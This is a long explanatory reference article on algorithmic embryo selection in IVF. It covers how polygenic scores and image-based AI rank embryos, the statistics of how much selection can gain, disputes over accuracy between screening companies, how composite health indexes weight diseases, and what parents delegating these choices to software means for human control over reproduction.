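# Algorithms that choose embryos and genetic variants, and human control over reproduction

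## What is chosen in IVF, and what losing control would mean

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which embryologists fertilise eggs outside the body and a doctor then places an embryo in the womb. One round of treatment can yield several embryos, and choosing which to transfer first is called embryo selection. Embryologists have long done this by looking at embryos under a microscope. Clinics and patients can now also use software that compares embryos using pictures or DNA.

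Suppose a couple has five frozen embryos. A testing company has analysed a few cells from each and ranked the embryos by score, from 81 down to 54. The couple read the first page of the report, talk it over and ask the clinic to transfer the embryo that scored 81. The decision is formally theirs, but they did not choose which diseases went into the score, do not know how much each disease counted, and could not explain why this embryo scored higher than the one with 78.

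The couple is hypothetical, but services of this kind exist. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that embryo-screening companies claim to have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and to have helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. In the scenario at issue, parents and clinics rely on rankings more and more, until people approve choices they neither made nor understood. This is a conjecture about where the practice could go, and the present numbers are far too small to show whether it is right.

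### How a clinic comes to have several embryos

A patient first takes hormones that make her ovaries ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a thin needle attached to an ultrasound probe, usually under sedation, and the laboratory fertilises them, often by injecting a single sperm into each mature egg. The embryos grow for five or six days until they are large enough for an embryologist to remove five to ten cells from each. The laboratory keeps the embryos frozen while it tests the DNA in those cells. Hachette Learning's *Preventing genetic conditions before birth* describes these steps.

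According to *The tyranny of choice*, by the law professor Sonia Suter (2018), embryologists used to take one cell for testing from a three-day-old embryo that had only eight. They now tend to wait until the embryo is a blastocyst, with 100 to 200 cells, and take several from its outer layer, which goes on to form the placenta. They take several because more cells make the test more reliable.

Many eggs never get that far. In the cohort behind *The reproductive potential of vitrified-warmed euploid embryos declines following repeated uterine transfers*, patients had a mean age of 33 and produced an average of 13.4 eggs at the first collection. About three quarters of the eggs were mature, about three quarters of those fertilised, and about 62% of the fertilised eggs became blastocysts, which left an average of 4.1 embryos to biopsy. A third of the 581 couples had no embryos to biopsy. Of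 the 1,641 embryos tested, 815 had the normal number of chromosomes, or roughly two for each couple with embryos to test. The numbers are lower for older women. In *The Association between Embryo Development and Chromosomal Results from PGT-A*, women with a mean age of 39 had a median of eight eggs and three blastocysts.

These figures mean that any ranking can do little at present, and a couple with only one normal embryo has no choice to hand over to an algorithm. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Ralph Porneso (2026) estimates that polygenic ranking needs at least about five embryos to be useful and concludes that it is poorly suited to infertile couples.

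### What the tests look for

Laboratories have tested embryos since the early 1990s, a practice called preimplantation genetic testing, or PGT. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, distinguishes four types. PGT-A counts chromosomes, because an embryo with too many or too few often fails to implant or miscarries. PGT-SR tests for chromosomes with missing, doubled or inverted segments. PGT-M tests for a single-gene condition, such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease, that a parent is known to carry. PGT-P, or polygenic embryo screening, estimates the risk of common diseases that many genes influence.

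The older tests mostly give a yes-or-no result, such as whether an embryo has the family's Huntington's variant. Chromosome counts can be less clear-cut, because some embryos have a mixture of normal and abnormal cells. In *HFEA Chair, Julia Chain, on what genomics mean for fertility treatment*, Chain, speaking as head of the British fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), called polygenic screening a fundamental break with earlier testing because it assesses how likely a condition is rather than whether it is present. Every embryo has some risk of every condition on the panel, and one that looks good for heart disease may look worse for breast cancer. People comparing twenty risks for each of five embryos may therefore want an algorithm, which they didn't need for yes-or-no results.

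Polygenic scores make the table possible. A genetic variant is a place in the genome where people differ, or one of the versions found there. Most variants that affect common diseases or height have very small effects individually. Porneso gives the effect of a single height variant as between a tenth of a millimetre and one millimetre per copy. A polygenic score counts the copies an embryo carries of each variant (none, one or two), multiplies each count by a weight researchers have estimated from large studies of adults, and adds up the results. The sum estimates a genetic tendency and does not account for diet, schooling, luck or medical advances over the next fifty years.

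Moving from an older test to a polygenic one can be a small step. Chain noted that laboratories now often use whole-genome sequencing for both chromosome and single-gene tests. *Polygenic risk scoring of human embryos* reports from its survey of media coverage that parents who already have a single-gene test could add polygenic scores without a second biopsy. Use of PGT-A is also growing. Chain described it as close to routine in the United States, and in Britain the share of surveyed patients who used it rose from 7% in 2021 to 13% in 2024.

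Image-based ranking software scores each embryo from microscope pictures or time-lapse video, usually for the chance that it will lead to a pregnancy. It doesn't analyze DNA or estimate a child's later risk of diabetes or height. A couple could in principle receive an image-based ranking that conflicts with a genetic one, since the embryo with the lowest predicted disease risk may not be the one most likely to implant.

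Neither sort of selection alters an embryo. Heritable editing would change DNA in an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants could inherit. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* adopts the philosopher Stephen Wilkinson's definition, in which selection aims "to create one possible future child rather than a different possible future child". *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) compares selection to picking a winning ticket in the genetic lottery. The embryos all come from the same two parents, which limits how much they can differ.

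### Five levels of delegation

Delegation means letting a system do part or all of the choosing. The five levels of delegation below and the four kinds of control described later are this reference's own classifications.

1. The system informs. It gives estimates for each embryo and leaves the comparing to the parents. This is present practice. The startup Genomic Prediction was already giving parents "report cards" on frozen embryos, with risk estimates for up to 11 diseases, when Genetic Literacy Project's *‘It raises all kind of questions about eugenics’* (2019) described the service.
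2. The system ranks. It weights the estimates, adds them into a composite index (one number per embryo) and sorts the embryos by it. This too is present practice. The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how Genomic Prediction and a rival, Herasight, offer a measure of which embryo is healthiest overall, though the answer depends on what the customer values.
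3. The system recommends. It names one embryo to transfer. The border with ranking is thin, since a list has a top. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), whose members run many of the clinics concerned, advises against any clinical use of polygenic screening for now, and ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) includes the warning that patients could take a ranking as a directive.
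4. The system preselects unless someone objects. The clinic prepares the top embryo by default, and the parents have a few days to refuse. This is a plausible extension. Suter imagined something close to it for the worst childhood diseases, which she expected most clinics' formulas to select against as a baseline, whatever the parents preferred.
5. The system selects without review. Staff transfer the embryo that the software picked, and no person examines the choice first. This is speculation.

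A level describes an arrangement between people and software, so the same program can sit at different levels for different users. The couple with the 81 received a ranking, but if they would have taken whichever embryo ranked first, they used it as a preselection. The clinic's records would not distinguish them from a couple who weighed every risk and then agreed with the ranking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, could therefore move people from ranking to something like automatic selection without any change to the software or the consent form.

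### Four things that control can mean

People who worry about "losing control" of reproduction may have quite different losses in mind.

Legal authority is the right to decide and to refuse. Parents have a good deal of it, but it has limits. Suter mentions doctors who declined patients' requests to transfer embryos with genes for deafness or dwarfism.

A couple who understand their choice know the reasons for it, even if they have never read the algorithm's code. They can explain roughly why one embryo ranked above another and how big the expected difference is.

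Fit is agreement between the outcome and the parents' own values. Haining and colleagues repeat a hard case from earlier work, in which one embryo has a 5% risk of type 2 diabetes by age 50 and the other has a 10% risk of Alzheimer's disease by age 80. Ranking the two requires a judgment about how bad each disease is and how much a late illness matters compared with an earlier one. Max Reilly, a Herasight client whom Michigan Public interviewed, mainly wanted to avoid Alzheimer's because he had seen what it did to people. An index that gave most of its weight to diabetes could select the wrong embryo for someone like him, even if all its probabilities were correct. Suter distinguishes generic algorithms, which use the same weights for every family, from individualized algorithms, which take their weights from the parents' stated preferences. An individualized algorithm could achieve a good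 fit even if the parents understand almost nothing about how it works.

Society's ability to change course is the power to notice where many separate choices are heading and to alter the rules. This power is collective, so no couple can hold it or lose it alone. Britain exercises it fairly directly. Parliament allows embryo tests only for certain purposes, and a committee of the regulator, the HFEA, approves testing for serious inherited conditions one condition at a time, with more than 1,900 approved so far. The HFEA's *Embryo testing and treatments for disease* states that polygenic screening falls outside those purposes and is unlawful in Britain. But Chain conceded that a 1990 law fits awkwardly with sequencing that can detect many conditions at once.

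None of these is control over how a child turns out. The bioethicist James Tabery told Michigan Public that screening creates an "illusion of control that doesn't actually exist", and Haining and colleagues warn of a similar fallacy. Parents never had that control, so an algorithm cannot take it from them, but screening can lead them to believe they have bought it.

Parents can have legal authority over which embryo to use and still misunderstand what they are choosing, as type 1 diabetes shows. ASRM's ethics opinion cites an estimate that polygenic selection lowers the risk of the disease by 35% for children of parents with European ancestry. Since the disease affects about 0.34% of the American population, this is an absolute reduction of only 0.12 percentage points, from about 34 cases per 10,000 children to 22. Suppose a couple with no family history see "35% lower risk" beside one embryo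 and choose it over another that they would have preferred on other grounds. The clinic does as they ask, and nobody has pressured them. But they believe they have removed about a third of a serious danger, and don't realize that the risk was only about 1 in 300 to begin with.

The same relative reduction in risk could mean more to another family. Christian Ward, who has type 1 diabetes, told Michigan Public that he signed up for screening mainly to avoid passing it on. When a parent has the disease, the starting risk is higher, so an equal relative reduction would prevent the disease in more children. A couple therefore need to know their own baseline risk to interpret the percentage, and a ranked list can easily leave it out. Patients consent to plenty of medicine they could not explain, and a good genetic counsellor could clear up this mistake in a few minutes. The composite index poses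 a harder problem, because parents would have to learn what its weights are before they could disagree with them.

### Where the question came from

The worry began with a forecast that couples would have many embryos to choose from. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, argued in his 2016 book *The End of Sex* that scientists would learn to make eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells such as skin, a technique now called in vitro gametogenesis (IVG). That would remove the hormone injections and egg collection, the main reasons fertile couples do not use embryo testing. Greely called the result "Easy PGD", after preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the older name for PGT. Stanford Law School's *The End of Sex?* summarises a version in which a couple would make 100 embryos, receive a DNA dossier on each and pick one. In 2016 Greely thought this was about 20 years away, and he wanted the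 public to debate it rather than leave the matter to lawyers, bioethicists and fertility doctors alone.

His parents still choose for themselves, "at times with great difficulty", according to *The next sexual revolution will happen in a lab, not a bed* in Maclean's. In her 2018 article, Suter doubted that people could compare even a handful of full genetic profiles, let alone a hundred, and expected clinics, professional societies and companies to offer formulas that would do it for them. She asked whether this remedy might be worse than the problem. Following a generic algorithm, she wrote, "would literally be handing over the decision", and the formula's weights would reflect the largely hidden values of whoever wrote it. She conceded that this future was speculative, though highly plausible.

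Others have since restated the concern with a focus on artificial intelligence. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative advocacy body, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) object to opaque systems making judgements that were once left to human conscience. Suter had expected large numbers of embryos to create the demand for algorithms, but by then companies were already selling scores and rankings to couples who had only the few embryos that ordinary IVF produces.

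## How software turns an embryo's DNA into a place in a ranking

Companies that sell polygenic embryo screening need other material besides cells from the embryos. When NPR (2026) visited Herasight's laboratory in North Carolina, the trays also held saliva and blood samples, and the company sequences the parents' DNA as well. Software uses the resulting data to work out which genetic variants each embryo carries. It then adds up the variants' effects into a score for each disease or trait, converts the scores into risks, and can combine the risks into one number that ranks the embryos. Combining the risks requires a judgment about how bad each disease would be compared with the others, which no laboratory can read from DNA.

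### Reading DNA from a few cells

The five to ten cells that an embryologist removes contain too little DNA to read directly, so the laboratory first copies it many times over. The copying is uneven, and if an embryo inherited different versions of a variant from its mother and father, one version may be copied and the other missed. The embryo then appears to have two copies of the same version. Geneticists call this common error allele drop-out, and the review *The clinical application and challenges of preimplantation genetic testing* describes it as an inherent limit of biopsied samples. *Aligning genotyping and copy number data in single trophectoderm biopsies* reports an average drop-out rate of 18.6% among 1,560 biopsied embryos, excluding 36 that gave no usable result. The opposite error, in which the test detects a version the embryo doesn't have, had a rate of 1.57%.

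A score calculated from such data without correction would be poor, but software can use the parents' DNA to correct many of the errors. A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a single copy made up of long stretches from both. If the software has both parents' genomes, it needs only enough readings from the embryo to tell which parental copy each stretch came from, and it can then fill in the rest. In *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* (2021), Tellier, Eccles and colleagues, several of whom worked for Genomic Prediction, claim an accuracy of 99.6% after correcting each embryo's data against its parents and sibling embryos. Herasight applies a similar idea to the raw data from an ordinary chromosome test, so a clinic can offer polygenic screening without using a specialised embryo laboratory.

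A company reported the 99.6% figure for its own method, but reading errors are probably not the main weakness of polygenic screening. A single misread variant can reverse the result of a test for cystic fibrosis, but it barely changes a score that adds up thousands of variants with tiny effects, and random errors partly cancel out. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, raises a problem that more accurate reading would not solve. Some embryos are mosaics of genetically different cells, and the biopsied cells come from the layer that forms the placenta, so they may not match the cells that become the child.

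### From variants to a score

In symbols, a polygenic score is

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

where x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant that the embryo carries, β₁ is that variant's effect size, meaning the average difference in the trait that goes with each copy, and m is the number of variants. Suppose a height score used only three variants, with effect sizes of +0.8, +0.3 and −0.5 millimetres. An embryo with two copies of the first and one each of the others would score 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4 millimetres.

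The effect sizes come from genome-wide association studies. Researchers collect DNA and health records from very large numbers of adults and check, for each variant, whether people with more copies of it are taller or have a disease more often. For a disease, the effect size is usually a change in the odds of having it. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes a type 2 diabetes score that draws on data from about 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without it. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so adding up all the associations would count the same signal several times. Developers use statistical methods to divide the effect among the neighbours. The number of variants differs enormously between scores. A breast cancer score for East Asian women uses 263, while Herasight assigns weights to about 7.3 million for each disease.

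None of this requires knowing what a variant does, and Porneso notes that almost all the variants lie in parts of the genome with no known function. The effect sizes also reflect the circumstances of the people in the study. In his extreme example, if researchers could derive scores for educational achievement from sixteenth-century women, those scores would predict nothing about achievement today. An embryo chosen now will reach middle age in the 2070s, but its score is based on effect sizes from people who grew up in the twentieth century.

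The raw sum means little to parents. Software compares it with the scores of a reference population to get a percentile, then uses how common the disease is to convert that percentile into a risk. In Herasight's example, a person with a high diabetes score might have a 40% chance of the disease, and a person with a low score might have a 10% chance.

### How much picking the top embryo gains

Geneticists measure a score's accuracy with R², the share of the variation between people that the score accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and Porneso puts the average for current trait scores at about 0.10. If a couple pick the embryo with the best score, the expected gain over picking one at random is approximately

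gain = i(n) × √(R²/2)

The result is in standard deviations of the trait, the usual unit for how widely people differ. Here, n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, also in standard deviations. It is 1.163 for five draws and 1.539 for ten. The square root is the spread of the predictions among one couple's embryos.

The factor of one half is there because the embryos are siblings. In *PEStimate*, a paper on an online calculator for embryo screening, Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) divide each embryo's score into the average of its parents' scores, which all the embryos share, and a part that depends on which of its parents' genetic variants it inherited. Each part accounts for half the variance in scores across the population. Selection can only make use of the second part. If both parents have high scores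 for diabetes, their embryos will mostly have high scores too, and even the top-ranked one may have a higher risk than a random child from another family.

With an R² of 0.10, √(0.10/2) is about 0.224, so the expected gain is 0.26 standard deviations with five embryos and 0.34 with ten. Doubling the number of embryos adds only about a third to the gain, and each further embryo adds less. Herasight says the middle 95% of men's heights span 12 inches, so one standard deviation is about 3 inches. Choosing among five embryos would then add about 0.8 inches with a height score whose R² is 0.10, and about 1.7 inches with one whose R² is 0.50, Herasight's example of a powerful height score. The eventual height would remain very uncertain, since by Herasight's calculation even the more powerful score leaves a range of 8 inches.

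Diseases need one more step, because a person either has diabetes or doesn't. Geneticists assume that everyone has some underlying liability to a disease, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. Liability depends on the polygenic score, genetic factors that the score misses, and everything else, including chance. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduces the child's expected liability. A reduction of 0.26 standard deviations would cut a 1% lifetime risk to about 0.44%, and a 30% risk to about 21%. The relative reduction is larger for the rare disease (56% against 29%), but, as with type 1 diabetes, the absolute reduction is only about half a percentage point, against 9 for the common disease.

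All these figures assume that every embryo could lead to a birth. If the top-ranked embryo fails to implant or miscarries, the couple move on to the next, so their child is the best-scoring of the embryos that could lead to a birth. Klausner and colleagues point out that earlier estimates ignored this and were therefore too high. In one of their comparisons, where each transferred embryo has a 40% chance of being born, the expected gain among couples who have a birth falls from 0.26 to about 0.12 standard deviations with five embryos, and from 0.34 to about 0.22 with ten. Using the average number of potential births in the formula would still overstate the benefit, because each additional potential birth adds less than the one before, so cycles with more than the average don't make up for cycles with fewer.

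### How accurate the scores are between siblings

The R² in the formula should measure how well a score predicts differences between siblings. Developers often measure it among unrelated people, where it can be higher because families differ in income, diet and neighbourhood as well as in DNA. A variant that happens to be more common in well-off families can look as if it protects against disease. These family differences don't help in choosing between a couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same family. Scores lose more accuracy between siblings for educational attainment than for most diseases, because schooling depends so much on family background.

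Companies now claim that most of their disease scores pass this test. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (Moore, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind Herasight's scores, reports no loss of accuracy within families for 16 of 17 diseases, all except osteoporosis. Its highest R² is 0.21, for type 2 diabetes. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi, reports similar accuracy within and between families for eight of nine diseases, based on 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. Its highest R² is 0.229, also for type 2 diabetes. Orchid makes a similar claim in *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families*.

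Comparing siblings is the right test, but these are the companies' own results. The benefits they advertise are modeled, because nobody has followed screened embryos to the age when people develop type 2 diabetes. Moore and colleagues calculate that if both parents have diabetes, choosing among ten embryos would lower the child's risk by 12 to 20 percentage points, from a baseline that Herasight puts at 50%. Cordogan and colleagues estimate relative reductions of 27% to 67%, depending on the disease, for couples of European ancestry with five chromosomally normal embryos. Both calculations require more normal embryos than many patients get from one round of IVF.

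Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), at a fertility hospital in Changsha, China, reported weaker results for breast cancer in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*. They tested the 263-variant score on 74 women with the disease and 110 sisters without it, and measured how often a randomly chosen affected woman would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one. A coin toss would get this right 50% of the time and a perfect score 100%. The breast cancer score was right 60% of the time, with a confidence interval of 52% to 68%. A similar score reaches 63% to 64% in ordinary population studies, so accuracy was only slightly lower among sisters than among strangers. The companies' statements that they found no loss of accuracy within families are therefore easy to misread as evidence that the scores are strong.

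The same team then applied the score to 1,722 embryos whose parents had sought testing for single-gene conditions. These patients had good prospects, yet only 55% of their treatment cycles produced three or more transferable embryos. In a typical cycle, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos were about 25 percentiles apart. Picking the embryo with the lowest cancer score, rather than the best-looking one that an embryologist would have picked, lowered the average percentile by 12 points, or by 10 when the simulation excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes. When both parents were in the top fifth for risk, 71% of their embryos were too, compared with 7% when at least one parent was in the bottom fifth. Wang and colleagues stress that a better percentile is not a health benefit and that their study did not demonstrate one.

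### What the companies say about one another

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from competitors. Herasight examined Genomic Prediction's online calculator, which showed a 38% lower risk of type 2 diabetes from choosing among five embryos. According to the small print, the calculation used five unrelated people. Herasight recalculated it for five siblings and got 27%. The original figure is about 1.4 times as large, close to the square root of two, which is the inflation expected from leaving out the factor of one half. Klausner and colleagues, who are academics, describe the same flaw, although their co-author Shai Carmi had commented on a draft of Herasight's white paper.

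Herasight complained that Orchid had included age in the models it used to report accuracy. Older people have more diabetes and much more Alzheimer's disease, so a model that includes age predicts well even if its genetic part is weak. Age can't help rank embryos, because they are all the same age. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight calculated that Orchid's published result implied an R² of about 0.17 with age in the model, while another figure in Orchid's footnotes implied only about 0.05. With five embryos, the expected gain would be 0.34 standard deviations at the higher R² and 0.18 at the lower. By the end of July 2025, Orchid had added an Alzheimer's figure without age. In August it defended its original comparison, saying it had used the same method as the academic paper it was comparing itself with.

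Herasight's most damaging finding was about Nucleus's score for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). From five customer reports, Herasight worked out that the score used 12 variants, yet the stated risks implied that it explained at least 4% of the variation. The best models use millions of variants and explain about 1%. Herasight rebuilt the score and tested it on British data, where it did no better than chance. The reports were for adults and dated from June 2025 or earlier, before Cordogan and colleagues published their nine new scores, none of them for ADHD.

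Herasight sells a competing product and chose which comparisons to make. It claims that its scores have an average R² more than double Orchid's and nearly three times Genomic Prediction's. But it set out its calculations in enough detail for others to check, and there is independent evidence of the calculator error. A couple reading the three companies' websites would have been unlikely to find these problems, because they would have needed to notice a tooltip, know that siblings vary less than strangers, and understand why age doesn't belong in the model.

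### Ancestry and circumstances

Most association studies have used people of European descent, and scores lose accuracy as the family's ancestry becomes more distant from that of the people studied. The review *Prenatal genomics and autism* warns that using such scores in prenatal care would turn this gap in research into unequal medical care. Moore and colleagues measured the decline and say they reduced it, especially for African and East Asian populations, by giving more weight to variants with known biological functions. Herasight concedes that gaps remain. Cordogan and colleagues report that their scores kept "significant statistical power in non-European groups", but a score can predict better than chance and still be much less accurate than it is for Europeans.

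Under the gain formula, a fall in R² from 0.10 to 0.025 would halve the expected gain for a couple with five embryos, from 0.26 to 0.13 standard deviations. The report would look the same, but its ranking of the embryos would depend more on chance. Calibration can correct the stated risks so that they don't exaggerate the differences between embryos, but it can't restore the lost accuracy.

*Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* found that a polygenic score's accuracy depends on people's age, sex and socio-economic status, even when they have similar ancestry. A company can therefore quote an R² that is correct for the volunteers in a biobank but wrong for a particular customer's future child.

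### Whether two providers would agree

In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2024), researchers simulated ten embryos per couple and ranked them for height and diabetes risk with the six most widely used scoring methods. No two methods chose the same top embryo more than half the time. Sometimes one method ranked an embryo last and another ranked it first. Even repeating a single method could change the order, presumably because some methods use random sampling.

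Rankings can also change as scores improve. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, describes a realistic improvement over a few years, in which the share of variation that a score explains rises from 5% to 10%. According to the review, the top embryo of five would then keep its place only 54% of the time. Couples often return to their frozen embryos for a second child, and they might learn that their first child's embryo would no longer rank at the top.

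This disagreement is less alarming than it looks. Random picks would agree on the best of ten embryos 10% of the time and on the best of five 20% of the time, so the methods share a good deal of information. They are also most likely to disagree when two embryos have nearly equal scores, and in that case the couple lose little by choosing either. But a numbered list doesn't show whether the gap between first and second place is large or negligible. These results also come from simulations and predictions about scoring methods. Sending the same real embryos to several companies would be a more direct test, and parents considering a purchase would learn more from it than from another R² value.

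### Combining the risks into one number

The rankings described so far each cover a single disease or trait. A couple who receive estimates for 15 diseases have 15 rankings, which may conflict. Tellier and colleagues, writing about Genomic Prediction's product, say that doctors, counsellors and patients "require a uni-dimensional ranking metric" for practical reasons. A composite index combines the risks into a single score, weighting each risk by how harmful the disease is.

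The weights can decide which embryo comes first. In a hypothetical pair, embryo A has a 20% risk of diabetes and a 2% risk of schizophrenia, while embryo B has a 30% risk of diabetes and a 0.5% risk of schizophrenia. If diabetes has a harm weight of 3 and schizophrenia a weight of 10, the expected harm is 0.20 × 3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.80 for A and 0.30 × 3 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.95 for B. The index ranks A first because its expected harm is lower. The table shows the results when only the weight for schizophrenia changes.

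| Weight for diabetes | Weight for schizophrenia | Expected harm, A | Expected harm, B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | A |
| 3 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 3 | 25 | 1.10 | 1.025 | B |

The order flips when the weight on schizophrenia rises above 20. Someone who thinks schizophrenia is five times as bad as diabetes should choose A, someone who thinks it is eight times as bad should choose B, and no improvement in genetics will settle which of them is right. Prediction errors can also affect the ranking. With the original weights of 3 and 10, if B's true risk of diabetes were 25% instead of 30%, its expected harm would be 0.80, the same as A's.

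### Where the weights come from

Suter described in 2018 how clinics might set such weights if patients had hundreds of embryos to choose from. With an individualized algorithm, parents would answer a questionnaire about the diseases and traits they care about. They could assign the weights themselves, or rank the features by importance and let the software convert that order into weights. She compared this to dating sites that match people by their answers and by how much each question matters to them. She expected many parents to find even this too hard or too abstract.

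A generic algorithm spares them the effort. Suter's version gives each disease points for severity, age of onset, and the impairment or suffering it causes, then discounts the points by the probability that an embryo with the relevant variants will develop the disease. She likened the result to the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, death as 0, and a year with an illness as something in between, so ten years at a quality of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts losses instead, so a higher figure is worse. Suter observed that two formulas covering the same categories can still choose different embryos if they weight the categories differently.

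Parents could also modify a generic algorithm with what she called a deal breaker. The software first removes every embryo with a raised risk of the condition the parents most want to avoid, then ranks the rest. Her example was coeliac disease, because it requires a special diet. The rule can also admit only embryos with a high score for a favoured trait. Alternatively, the software can rank all the embryos first and let the parents apply their own rule to the few at the top. The order affects the result, because an embryo with excellent overall health and an average score for the favoured trait would never reach the ranking if the trait rule came first.

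Someone also has to decide what counts as a raised risk. For a single-gene disease the line is often obvious, but polygenic risk is continuous, so a cutoff can separate embryos with almost identical risks. In the example above, a rule excluding any embryo with a schizophrenia risk over 1% would remove A, however little weight the parents gave to schizophrenia in the index. Exclusion rules also do little to lower the risk of one disease. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, summarises research in which excluding high-risk embryos reduced relative risk by less than 10%, while choosing the lowest-risk embryo could reduce it by close to 50% with some current scores. Exclusion has a smaller effect because few embryos are above a high cutoff, and the models assume that the couple pick at random from those below it.

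Individualized weighting already happens on a small scale. In a post called *My Family's Embryo Selection Process*, a couple describe how they each wrote down a weight for every disease and trait, then compared their numbers. They often disagreed because one knew something about a disease that the other didn't, and they soon changed their minds. Sometimes they had different values, and they kept their different numbers after talking it through. They averaged the two sets, multiplied each embryo's predictions by the weights and added up the results. With a weight of −120 for each percentage point of bipolar risk, an embryo with a 0.5% risk would lose 60 points. The couple could explain their ranking because they had made every judgement in it, but the process took work and a comfort with spreadsheets that most patients may not have.

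### The indexes on sale

According to Live Science (2026), four companies offer polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Astral Codex Ten describes two composite indexes, Genomic Prediction's embryo health score and Herasight's longevity index. Both are generic algorithms in Suter's sense.

Genomic Prediction, which now operates as LifeView, has published the method behind its index. The formula appears in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*:

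G = Q₁(A₁ − P₁) + Q₂(A₂ − P₂) + …

For each disease, P is the embryo's predicted risk, A is the average risk in the population, and Q is the number of years by which the disease shortens life, taken from the medical literature. A higher G is better. The population averages are the same for all embryos of the same sex, so they don't affect how those embryos rank against each other. Their ranking depends on the predicted risks and the weights Q, as in the example of A and B. The original index covered 11 diseases. Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022) extended it to 20, including schizophrenia, in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, and again derived the weights from effects on life expectancy.

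Weighting by years of life lost is a substantive choice, although it looks technical. A disease that causes decades of distress but rarely kills gets a small weight, while one that kills in old age can get a larger one. A QALY-based index would also count years lived in poor health and could rank the embryos differently. Tellier and colleagues acknowledge that their list of diseases was not "necessarily optimal" and that aiming for quality of life or cardiovascular health could change the weights.

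The evidence that the index works is mixed. Selecting against some diseases does not appear to raise the risk of others on the list. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) describes a company-linked test on more than 11,000 pairs of adult siblings, in which choosing the sibling with the better index lowered the risk of all 11 diseases, by between 4% for testicular cancer and 46.9% for heart attack. Widen and colleagues found no significant increase in risk for any of their 20 diseases. But Herasight noted that in Widen and colleagues' paper, the reduction between siblings was not statistically distinguishable from zero for 11 of the 20, including breast cancer and schizophrenia. Both readings can be correct, because an index may lower total risk through a few common diseases with good scores while having no detectable effect on the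 others. A parent who cares most about breast cancer or schizophrenia would not learn this from the total.

Widen and colleagues also estimated an overall benefit of roughly 4 DALYs from choosing the best of ten people over an average one. The siblings in their data came only in pairs and trios, so the ten must have been unrelated. For ten embryos from one couple, the factor of one half would lower the figure to about 3, before allowing for embryos that never lead to a birth.

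Herasight has been less open about its index than about its individual scores. Its account of the 17 disease scores gives the accuracy of each and explains how they were tested, but doesn't include weights for combining them, and the company does not appear to have published the longevity index's weights elsewhere. A customer of Genomic Prediction could look up the published method, find that it ranks embryos by years of life lost, and object. Herasight's customers can tell from the name that the index is about living longer, but not how much a given risk of Alzheimer's disease lowers an embryo's score.

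## What fertility clinics have already handed to AI

Few couples have used a polygenic index, so there is little evidence about how people behave once one has ranked their embryos. Image-based ranking provides better evidence because clinics already use it, researchers have tested it in randomised trials, and sociologists have watched embryologists work with the scores. But parents have long left the comparison of embryos under the microscope to an embryologist, so the embryologist, rather than the parents, now hands part of that work to software.

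### From pictures to a score

An embryologist who grades a blastocyst by eye judges how far it has expanded and how good its inner and outer cells look. Experienced embryologists often disagree. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten embryologists each picked one embryo to transfer for each of 100 cases, and all ten agreed in half of them.

Embryo-selection software works from a single picture, usually of a five-day-old embryo, or from a video made in a time-lapse incubator, whose built-in camera photographs the embryos every few minutes so that nobody has to take them out. One of the best-tested programs is iDAScore, sold by the fertility company Vitrolife. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses 128 images of each embryo to score the chance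 of pregnancy. The program is a neural network, so its developers adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs matched known examples. They used 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics, but knew the result of a transfer for only 14,644. Embryologists had chosen which embryos to transfer, so the examples of success all came from embryos that people had already judged promising.

Some networks learn from embryologists' judgements instead of from pregnancies. *Deep learning applications for human embryo assessment using time-lapse imaging* (AlSaad, Abusarhan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 studies and found that 54% used these judgements as the correct answers. A network trained this way may be faster and more consistent than an embryologist, but it learns to reproduce embryologists' opinions, including the mistaken ones. In 94% of the studies the researchers used only old records, and all but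 one study relied entirely on private data.

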